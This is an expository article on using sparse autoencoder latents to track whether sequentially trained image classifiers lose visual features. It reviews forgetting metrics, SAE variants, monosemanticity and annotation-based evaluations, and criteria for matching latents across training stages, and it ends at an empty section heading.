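# Sparse autoencoder latents as concept proxies for tracking features in sequentially trained vision models

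## Sequential training, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Sequential training, also called continual learning, means training one model on a series of tasks, each with its own data, without full access to the data of earlier tasks. A vision model trained this way usually becomes worse at classifying images from earlier tasks, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show why. The model may have stopped encoding visual patterns that it used before, or it may still encode them in a form that its classifier no longer maps to the right classes.

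A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector, the list of numbers a layer produces for an image, as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each direction has its own coefficient, called a latent. If a latent is a fair concept proxy, meaning a stand-in for a recurring visual pattern, researchers can follow it from one training stage to the next to see whether the pattern survives. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for image classifiers.

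### Forgetting, and how researchers test for it

The problem predates deep learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on separate datasets in turn and found drastic losses after only a little training on the new data. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than forgetting in people. It happens because training on the new task moves the weights towards values that suit that task, and so usually away from those that suited the old one. Limited capacity is not the cause, since the same network learns both tasks when their data are interleaved.

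How much a model appears to forget depends on how it is tested. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a model that first learns cats and dogs and later cows and horses. Under task-incremental evaluation, the model is given the task each test image comes from, so it only has to distinguish cats from dogs, or cows from horses. Under class-incremental evaluation, it must also distinguish cats from cows, which never appeared together in training.

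The same study split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. A network with no protection against forgetting ended with an average accuracy of 61.4% under task-incremental evaluation and 7.7% under class-incremental. The lower figure is less than the 10% that a perfect classifier of only the last ten classes would score. Filus and colleagues use the task-incremental test, so the accuracy losses they report do not come from confusion between classes of different tasks.

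Four training strategies recur in this literature. Plain fine-tuning, usually labelled SGD after the optimiser (stochastic gradient descent), continues training on the new task's data with no measure to prevent forgetting. It is the baseline for how much a network forgets.

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² to the new task's loss, where θᵢ is a weight of the network and θ′ᵢ is its value at the end of the previous task. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the previous task's loss, so EWC most strongly penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for that task.

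*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) proposes a method, LwF, that needs no old images. LwF first passes each new image through the old network and records the network's probabilities for the old classes. Training then fits the new labels while keeping the old-class outputs close to the recorded ones.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dark Experience Replay++ (DER++), which keeps a small buffer of past images with their labels and the logits (raw class scores) that the network produced when each image entered the buffer. Later training mixes in these images and penalises the network both for misclassifying them and for producing logits that differ from the stored ones.

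Filus and colleagues used each strategy to train a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five classes. Random guessing within a task would score 20%.

| Strategy | First task, before the second (%) | First task, after the second (%) | Change (points) | Second task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.3 | 66.9 | −26.4 | 96.4 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | −26.3 | 89.0 |
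| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | −7.8 | 96.5 |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | −0.5 | 95.3 |

The EWC model in the table starts 21 points below the SGD model, but the penalty cannot explain this gap because there is no earlier task to protect during the first task. The more likely reason is a difference in the training settings, which Filus and colleagues took from a public code library called Mammoth. The EWC model also lost as many points as the SGD model, so the penalty did not reduce forgetting here. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, by contrast, EWC reached 76.3% under task-incremental evaluation, close to the 78.8% of a network trained on all tasks at once. A difference between "EWC" and "SGD" in the CIFAR-10 experiments may therefore reflect two differently trained starting models as much as the penalty itself.

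### What accuracy and similarity scores leave out

Average accuracy hides differences between tasks. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% and 0%. Reporting each task separately fixes this, but low accuracy on a task still doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost information about it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi et al., 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose that training on a new task only shuffles the order of the neurons in a model's last hidden layer. The old task's output weights still fit the old order, so accuracy on that task collapses, although the layer carries exactly the same information as before.

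They addressed this with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen activations to test what a simple readout can recover. They fitted one probe to the first task's images before the network learned the second task, fitted a new one afterwards, and compared the two on test images. On CIFAR-10 split into two tasks, the ResNet's own accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 63%, while probe accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from a mismatch between the layer and the old output weights.

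Longer task sequences cause more loss that a new probe cannot recover. After plain fine-tuning on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, and a new probe raised it only to 64.8%. A probe also needs labelled images from the old task, and its success shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

Another family of measures compares activations directly, without labels. The usual one is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold a layer's activations at the earlier stage, with one row per image and one column per neuron, each column centred on zero, and let Y hold the activations for the same images at the later stage. Linear CKA is

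‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 when the stages agree, and it stays at 1 if the neurons only change order, if the whole space rotates, or if every activation grows by the same factor. CKA therefore passes the shuffling test that accuracy fails. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) recommends it for unsupervised continual learning, on the ground that low accuracy on an old task need not mean that the representation changed much.

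But CKA gives one number for a whole layer. If a layer encodes two uncorrelated features of equal strength, one per neuron, erasing either feature gives a CKA with the original layer of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The score therefore doesn't show which feature was lost.

The size of the CKA score also doesn't track how much the probe loses. Davari and colleagues compared their probe results with CKA values that Ramasesh and colleagues had measured in the same two-task setting. In the ResNet's next-to-last block, CKA had fallen to 0.31, while the probe lost 1.1 points. In its last block, CKA was 0.22 and the probe lost 5.7 points. In the last block of a VGG network, an older convolutional design, CKA was much higher, at 0.66, but the probe lost 6.1 points.

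Probes are coarse, like CKA, though they don't share its other faults. A probe that separates birds from trucks may stay accurate after the network has stopped encoding beaks, as long as it still encodes feathers. Finding out which feature changed requires describing the layer in terms of features.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Individual neurons are poor concept proxies because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. A change in such a neuron's activity therefore has no single interpretation.

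Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, start instead from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a layer encodes each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the activation for an image x is a weighted sum of these directions:

h(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ.

Here φᵢ is the feature vector of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present in image x. The feature may be a complicated, non-linear function of the pixels, but its encoding in the layer is linear. Masip and colleagues adopt linear encoding as a working assumption, and SAE methods rely on the same assumption.

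In the equation, n can exceed the number of neurons. When a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, their vectors cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, following Elhage and colleagues (2022).

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: stripes as (1, 0), fur as (0, 1) and wheels as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both stripes and wheels, and the second to both fur and wheels, so both are polysemantic. An image of a truck, with wheels at strength 2, and an image of a tiger, with stripes and fur at strength 1.4 each, would both produce the activation (1.4, 1.4), so no later layer could distinguish them.

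Two numbers do not determine three unknowns, so resolving the ambiguity requires a further assumption. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many features a layer encodes are present in any one image.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE builds both assumptions into a small network. Its encoder computes the latents z from the activation h, and its decoder turns them back into an approximation ĥ of the same activation:

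z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Row k of the encoder matrix E determines when latent k turns on, and column k of the decoder matrix D, called the latent's decoder direction, determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Apart from the offset b, the decoder's output has the form described by the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of feature strengths and decoder directions in place of feature vectors.

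Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. Without a further constraint, the SAE could reconstruct well by switching on many latents at once. There are three common ways to prevent this.

The L1 method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents, so the full loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ. Lim, Choi and colleagues used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2024) on the vision part of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. In the example above, stripes and fur together reconstruct the activation exactly, and so does wheels alone. The latents sum to 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so L1 favours wheels. As a side effect, L1 pushes every latent towards zero, including those that belong in the sum.

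A TopK SAE drops the penalty and fixes the number of latents instead: for each input it keeps the K largest and sets all others to zero. Suppose that K = 1, that the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), that the encoder uses the same three vectors, and that all offsets are zero. For the activation (1.4, 1.4), the three latents come out as follows:

- stripes: 1 × 1.4 + 0 × 1.4 = 1.4
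- fur: 0 × 1.4 + 1 × 1.4 = 1.4
- wheels: 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.96

The SAE keeps wheels, and the decoder returns 1.96 × (0.7, 0.7), which is about (1.37, 1.37). The result falls slightly short because the vector (0.7, 0.7) is slightly shorter than 1. The squared error is under 0.002, compared with 1.96 if the SAE had kept stripes and returned (1.4, 0). Wheels is the right answer for the truck but the wrong one for the tiger, and the mistake can't be detected from the near-perfect reconstruction. Sparsity assumes that one explanation is more common than the other, and a good fit does not prove that the assumption held.

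BatchTopK loosens the TopK rule by keeping the K × B largest latent activations across a training batch of B images. A busy image can then use more latents than a plain one, while the average stays at K per image. Filus and colleagues use this variant with K = 10 and batches of 16, so they keep 160 activations per batch. After training, implementations usually replace this batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold, so that an image's code does not depend on the other images in its batch.

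The size of the dictionary is a separate choice, set by the expansion rate, which is the number of latents divided by the number of activation dimensions. Lim and colleagues used a rate of 64, which gave 49,152 latents for 768 dimensions, whereas Filus and colleagues used a rate of 2. A small dictionary probably combines patterns that would have separate latents in a large one, so the units a researcher tracks depend partly on this rate.

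Latents should be checked before use because some may be dead, meaning they never turn on for any image and so describe nothing. Filus and colleagues added a loss term that revives such latents, and they report a share of dead ones close to zero.

The other check is reconstruction quality, usually measured by R² = 1 − (Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the mean activation and the sums run over all images. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the mean. Filus and colleagues report values above 0.6, so their SAEs do much better than returning the mean but may leave up to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A feature in that unexplained part could change or vanish without affecting any latent.

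### Scoring a probe for a single latent

Instead of predicting an image's class, a linear probe can predict from the activations whether a particular latent was on for that image at an earlier stage. Ordinary accuracy is a poor score for such a probe because a sparse latent is off most of the time.

Suppose a latent is on for 50 of 1,000 images. A probe that always predicts "off" is right 95% of the time but has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on the "on" images and its accuracy on the "off" images. This probe scores 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

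F1 ignores the "off" images that the probe gets right. It combines recall, the share of the "on" images that the probe finds, with precision, the share of its "on" answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 0 by convention when the probe finds no "on" images. A better probe might find 40 of the 50 "on" images and wrongly flag 60 of the 950 others. Its plain accuracy is 93%, below the lazy probe's, and its balanced accuracy is about 87%. Its F1 is only 0.53 because 60 of its 100 "on" predictions are false alarms.

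## What it means for a latent to stand for a concept

If a latent that fired on penguins stops firing after the second task, the model may have lost a penguin feature. That conclusion depends on whether the latent stood for penguins to begin with.

Filus and colleagues define a concept as the way a network encodes a pattern that recurs across images and that the network uses to organise information. They compare it to the ears, nose and paws by which a person recognises a dog. A concept proxy is a latent that stands in for such a pattern. They don't equate the proxy with a human concept, and they expect it to be approximate and possibly less coherent. Looking at images can show that a pattern recurs, but it is weak evidence that the network uses the pattern to organise information.

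A latent is computed from a weighted combination of all the layer's neurons, so it differs from any single neuron. It also differs from a class label, since each CIFAR-10 image has exactly one label but activates about ten of Filus and colleagues' latents. A latent may cover part of a class, such as red cars, or span several classes, such as anything with wheels.

The direction that a linear probe learns from human labels is more like a latent, since it lies in the same activation space. But a researcher decides in advance what the probe should detect. A probe for striped bellies needs images labelled for them, while an SAE trains without labels and the researcher works out afterwards what each latent responds to. Human concepts also have boundaries that people can check. Most people would agree that a photograph of a penguin from behind shows a penguin, but a latent with penguins among its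 strongest images may be off for that photograph and on for a magpie.

### The argument for tracking latents

To get from "this latent stopped firing" to "the model lost a pattern that it relied on", six premises have to hold:

1. The model encodes recurring patterns as directions in its activation space.
2. The SAE finds directions that the model uses.
3. The latent fires on one coherent pattern.
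4. The latent isolates that pattern, leaving no part of it to other latents.
5. The latent means the same at a later stage.
6. The pattern matters to the model's output.

The first three can be tested on a single stage of the model by looking at its activations and the images that produce them. Isolation can fail even for a coherent latent, because an SAE may split one pattern across several latents. Only experiments that alter a latent can show that it affects the output.

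Most of the evidence that models encode patterns as directions comes from linear probes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict bird attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern, from the embeddings of CLIP and of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. On CLIP embeddings, the probes matched the annotations much better than the latents of any SAE tested. So the attributes are linearly readable, at least in large pretrained models.

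A probe shows that striped and plain breasts differ along some direction, but it doesn't show that the layer's activation is a sum of such directions, one per pattern, as the premise requires. The fairly good reconstructions in Filus and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the premise but don't establish it.

### Does the SAE find directions that the model uses?

Nobody knows the true feature vectors of a real network, so a learned dictionary cannot be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from known features. Each 100-dimensional activation was a sum of about 20 vectors from a set of 3,200. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. Then they compared each true feature with the closest decoder direction by cosine similarity, which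 is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

With all features equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as recovered if a decoder direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE types tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK and the two others recovered 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent.

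This bears directly on Filus and colleagues, who use BatchTopK and cite an R² above 0.6 as a sign that their SAEs are meaningful, but it doesn't transfer straightforwardly to their setting. Korznikov and colleagues used an expansion rate of 32 and point out that earlier synthetic studies, with rates near 2, set an easier problem. Filus and colleagues also use a rate of 2. Their R² doesn't show how many features the ResNet layer encodes. If it encodes only about twice as many features as it has dimensions, recovery may be much better than 9%. If it encodes far more, most features cannot have a latent of their own.

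On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had frozen random decoder directions. The second could train its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had frozen random encoder weights. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. The probe predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

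| SAE version | Variance explained | One-latent probe | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version held near its random start also nearly matched the fully trained SAE on interpretability. One language model described each latent, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions had an average accuracy of 0.88 for this version and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

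That version can learn more than "near random" suggests, however. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a substantial alignment. The fully random decoder is the stricter comparison, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Across three layers of two language models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, and significantly better probing and editing in about two thirds. Training an SAE therefore helps, but the gaps are small enough that a good score alone doesn't show that the SAE found the model's directions.

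The random-encoder version is the most relevant to image inspection because the encoder determines which inputs turn a latent on. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Coherent firing therefore seems to depend much more on a trained encoder than on accurate decoder directions, and a latent could fire on one recognisable pattern even if its decoder direction is not the model's own vector for that pattern. Filus and colleagues read their latents from the encoder, so wrong decoder directions would do less harm to their on/off counts than to claims about how the network stores a pattern.

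### Looking at the strongest images

Researchers usually find out what a latent responds to by ranking images by its activation and looking at the top few. Filus and colleagues show the top nine images for each of eight latents from several SAEs. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the top images for latent 370 show penguins, those for latent 274 show brown furry objects, and those for latent 425 show vehicles. The top images for latent 14, from an SAE trained on CIFAR-10 activations, show birds.

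Some other latents activate most strongly on images of unrelated objects, such as backpacks and towers for latent 146, and cats and cars for latent 677. Filus and colleagues describe both as lower-quality concepts and note that SAEs normally produce latents of uneven quality. They selected the examples, so the pictures don't show what share of latents are mixed like these or consistent like the penguin latent.

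Some of the cleanest examples also closely match a class label. King penguin is a class in Tiny ImageNet, and bird is a class in CIFAR-10. A classifier that separates its classes well groups each class's images together in its last layers, and an SAE can then assign a latent to that group. Such a latent is coherent, but tracking it adds little to tracking the class's accuracy. Brown fur, which presumably occurs in several classes, is a better example of what the method is meant to add.

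The top images also show only a latent's strongest activations. Latent 687, whose top images include bison on grass, was on for 76 test images, so the top nine make up only 12% of them. The weaker activations could come from brown rocks or horses. This matters for tracking because Filus and colleagues count a latent as on for an image whenever its activation exceeds its mean over the training images, which can be far below its activations on the top nine.

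Korznikov and colleagues sampled more widely when they inspected SAEs for CLIP, showing images at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each latent's activation. They did the same for SAEs with random weights. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. They judged this by eye, without a score, and included only latents that rarely activate.

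A latent's top-activating images are better used to guess which concept it stands for than to confirm that guess. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes this view and treats the latents of vision transformers as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the eye with a number. Their score measures how alike the images that activate a latent are, giving more weight to stronger activations. For latent k, let aₙ be its activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the image set. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m in a separate, pretrained image encoder. The score is

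MSₖ = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The formula as printed divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put any sparse latent close to 0, whereas Pach and colleagues report scores up to 1.00, so they presumably divided by the sum of the weights.)

Suppose a latent activates on two penguin images, at 1 and 0.8, and on one image of a tower, at 0.5. The penguin images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the tower. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04) / 1.7, or about 0.48. If the tower activated the latent at only 0.1, the score would rise to about 0.75. Unlike a row of top images, the score includes weak activations, but it gives them less weight.

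Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people two sets of images and asking which was more focused on a single thing. The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

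Their main result is for CLIP, with DINOv2 as the separate encoder. The best neuron in each of five layers scored only 0.01, while the best latent of a BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and dictionary size. At the expansion rate of 2 used by Filus and colleagues, the best latent scored between 0.72 and 0.79.

These scores are for the best unit in each dictionary, and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a high-scoring unit. A latent that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Density probably also contributes to the very low score for neurons. Most neurons are at least moderately active on most images, so their score approaches the average similarity of random image pairs, regardless of which images activate them most strongly.

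Filus and colleagues applied the score to their own latents in one configuration, Tiny ImageNet split into two tasks with LwF as the training strategy. They found that the latents scored well above a baseline that randomly reassigned the embeddings to images, and took this as quantitative support for using latents as concept proxies.

Greater embedding similarity than under random reassignment is only weak evidence that a latent stands for a concept, because the embeddings came from the same network whose activations the SAE was trained on. A latent turns on when an activation has a large component along its encoder direction. Images that turn on the same latent share that component, which tends to make their embeddings similar whether or not a person would see any resemblance. Random reassignment removes this shared component, so even an arbitrary direction in the activation space would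 usually beat the baseline. A more demanding test would take the embeddings from an unrelated encoder, as Pach and colleagues did, and compare the latents with those of an untrained SAE.

Klotz and colleagues found that on CLIP embeddings, the monosemanticity score averaged over all latents barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. They acknowledge that the score was designed to rate individual latents, not a whole SAE, but their result still counts against treating a higher average as evidence that a set of latents is meaningful.

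### Matching latents to annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues propose comparing latents with human annotations of the images. They used CUB, which contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for the latent whose on/off pattern across images best matches the annotation, as measured by F1.

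Klotz and colleagues also allowed several latents to jointly represent an attribute. They pick the best-fitting latent, set aside the annotated images it covers, and then pick the latent that best fits the rest, repeating this until another latent no longer improves F1. The attribute counts as detected if any of the chosen latents is on. Because large dictionaries match more attributes by chance, they subtract the F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size. For one SAE type on COCO, with up to ten latents per object, the trained SAE's F1 exceeded the untrained one's by 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 latents and by 0.40 with 2,048.

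A latent can still match a label by responding to things that often appear alongside the concept. The four images that most strongly activated one latent matched to the COCO label "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but not all showed a ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, for example with a solid breast pattern changed to a spotted one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed.

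When a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and latents matched to "solid" should switch off. TAPAScore is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. A perfect score is 2 for the bird pairs and 1 for the scenes, where objects are only removed. Trained SAEs scored clearly above zero, while the untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero. This is better evidence of coherent latents than the monosemanticity score, because the latents follow a visible change that a person specified.

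The test also showed that some matches were misleading. On the bird data with CLIP, TopK SAEs matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then dropped sharply. For BatchTopK SAEs, the two measures changed together, and matching was best at 512 latents.

The responses were also not very selective. Klotz and colleagues checked whether the edits changed latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same. With BatchTopK, the latents switched on or off for 24% of these attributes in the bird pairs and 12% in the scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, and some of it may come from flawed edits, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. But a researcher who saw one of these latents switch off could not safely conclude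 that its attribute was gone.

The annotations also limit the benchmark. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so they seem to follow the colour regardless of its location. They therefore don't match the human attribute, but orange plumage is still a coherent pattern, so a low match doesn't prove that a latent is a poor concept proxy. The benchmark also can't be applied directly to the latents that Filus and colleagues track, because CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet have class labels but no such attributes.

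### Coherent latents from untrained networks

Besides an untrained SAE, another baseline is an SAE trained normally on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description from example texts, then used it to try to predict which words in other texts activated the latent.

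In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. A control in which every occurrence of a word received fresh random noise scored near chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't give everything a high score. But in the smallest models the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer language models and chess models that also found a clear advantage for trained networks.

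An untrained network may yield coherent latents because its input is already sparse. Suppose the input x is a sparse sum of patterns, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the pattern vectors and z holds their strengths. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the strengths z are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still pick them out. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which in small simulations seemed to preserve the sparse structure and perhaps even strengthen it.

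The latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if the network builds more abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that an SAE has found learned features, but they explicitly don't claim that SAEs on trained networks find nothing more than SAEs on random networks do.

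No one seems to have published the equivalent experiment for vision, which would train SAEs on an untrained image network and score the latents. Korznikov and colleagues inspected random SAEs, but these were attached to a fully trained CLIP. The same mechanism is still plausible for images, because an untrained convolutional network passes on differences in colour, brightness and texture. A latent for brown furry objects could owe much of its coherence to brown pixels. A penguin latent is harder to explain this way, although black and white shapes on a pale background would partly explain it.

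A coherent latent follows some regularity in the images that is still present in the layer, but the network may not have learned to encode that regularity. A pattern that passes through random weights will probably also pass through weights altered by further training, so if a latent for such a pattern survives the second task, its survival would not show that the model retained something it had learned. Filus and colleagues could test for this by training an SAE on their ResNet-18 before its first task and tracking those latents through the same sequence. If the untrained network's latents survived about as often as the trained network's, the survival rate would mostly reflect the images.

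## When a latent is the same feature at two stages

A researcher has to decide which number computed from the changed network counts as a penguin latent's later value before asking whether the latent has survived the second task. There are three common ways to choose this number.

### Three criteria of sameness

When the SAE is frozen, its weights identify each latent. The researcher trains the SAE on activations from the earlier stage, then runs it unchanged on the later stage's activations for the same images. Latent 370, for example, is whatever row 370 of the encoder computes at either stage. Filus and colleagues use this criterion and call such an SAE task-anchored because it gives one task's features a fixed coordinate system.

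*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies public SAEs to fine-tuned copies of a small language model and argues that, because the SAE hasn't changed, any change in its latents must come from the model. That is correct, but it doesn't establish what kind of change took place. Interpreting an inactive latent as a lost feature also requires assuming that the network still uses the same direction for the same pattern.

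Matching doesn't require that assumption. The researcher trains a new SAE at each stage and pairs latents that behave alike, usually by comparing their activations on the same inputs. This requires both SAEs to have learned the pattern, ideally as one latent each. They often don't, even when the network hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their latents. A latent may therefore lack a match because of how the SAEs were trained rather than because the network changed.

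Researchers must also choose how to pair the latents. If each old latent is paired with its best match, several old latents can end up with the same new one. A one-to-one assignment prevents this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data* prefers the one-to-one rule but reports little practical difference between the two.

A crosscoder is an SAE variant trained on all stages together, with one shared sparse code and a separate decoder for each stage. Latents do not need to be matched across stages, because each latent has the same identity at every stage by construction. Since the architecture imposes this identity, it is not evidence that the latent represents the same feature throughout. If the network encodes one pattern at the first stage and a different one at the second, and both occur in the same images, a crosscoder could represent them with a single latent.

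Matching latents also requires a definition of similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decoder similarity, which compares the latents' decoder directions, from activation similarity, which compares the inputs that activate them. It proves that neither constrains the other, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

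Two latents can match in direction but not in when they fire, or the reverse. Suppose two SAEs each use one latent for penguins on ice and another for penguins in water, and all four latents add the same vector. The ice latent of one SAE and the water latent of the other then have identical directions but never fire together. For the reverse case, suppose every test image of a bird shows a beak and feathers equally strongly, and the layer encodes the two in orthogonal directions. One SAE's beak latent and the other's feather latent then always fire together, although their directions have a cosine of 0.

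Comparing latents across stages by their activations is safer than comparing their directions, which only works if both stages use the same coordinates. But activation similarity depends on the test images. For example, a beak latent and a feather latent can be distinguished only with images that show one without the other.

Two latents can also be only partly the same. Suvorikova and colleagues take each latent's share of the total squared activation and divide it among the latents of another SAE, so that most of it goes to similar latents. The amounts that each latent in the second SAE receives must add up to its own share. In a tiny language model, they compared two latents that both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost all of the first latent's share (98.75%) went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's share, a difference that a yes-or-no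 match would hide.

### A pattern that moves, vanishes or is replaced

Consider a layer with two neurons and a test set of 100 images, 20 of which show penguins and 20 trucks. After the first task, penguins produce the activation h = (1, 0) and all other images produce (0, 0). A frozen latent computes ReLU(h₁ − 0.5), where h₁ is the first neuron's activation, so it reads 0.5 for penguins and 0 for everything else. The second task could change the layer in any of these ways:

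| Change | Penguins | Trucks | Other images | Frozen latent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern moved | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 for every image |
| Pattern vanished | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 for every image |
| Pattern replaced | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 for trucks, 0 for the rest |

If the pattern has moved, a new latent computing ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) would pick out the penguins as well as the old one did. If the pattern has vanished, penguins give the same activation as every other image, so no readout can pick them out. The frozen latent reads 0 throughout in both cases, so no statistic computed from it alone can tell the two cases apart. This is why Filus and colleagues also fit a map from the later activations back to the earlier ones. In this example, a map that swaps the two neurons would restore the pattern if it had moved, but no map could restore it if it had vanished.

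After replacement, the latent still fires on 20 of the 100 images, just as strongly as before, but the image-by-image correlation between its earlier and later readings is −0.25. A researcher who only counted how often it fires would make the opposite mistake and conclude that the penguin feature had survived.

Matching handles all three cases correctly. If the pattern for penguins had moved, an SAE trained on the later activations would have a penguin latent with a correlation of 1 to the earlier one. If the pattern had vanished or trucks had replaced it, no latent in the new SAE would activate for penguins.

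Real layers, however, encode many other patterns, and some overlap with the lost one. Suppose the penguin pattern has vanished but a third neuron responds to snow, which appears in 25 of the images, including all 20 with penguins. A snow latent in the new SAE would have a correlation of 0.87 with the old penguin latent. Most researchers would accept that as a match, even though the network can no longer distinguish a penguin in snow from an empty snowfield.

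### A frozen SAE before and after adaptation

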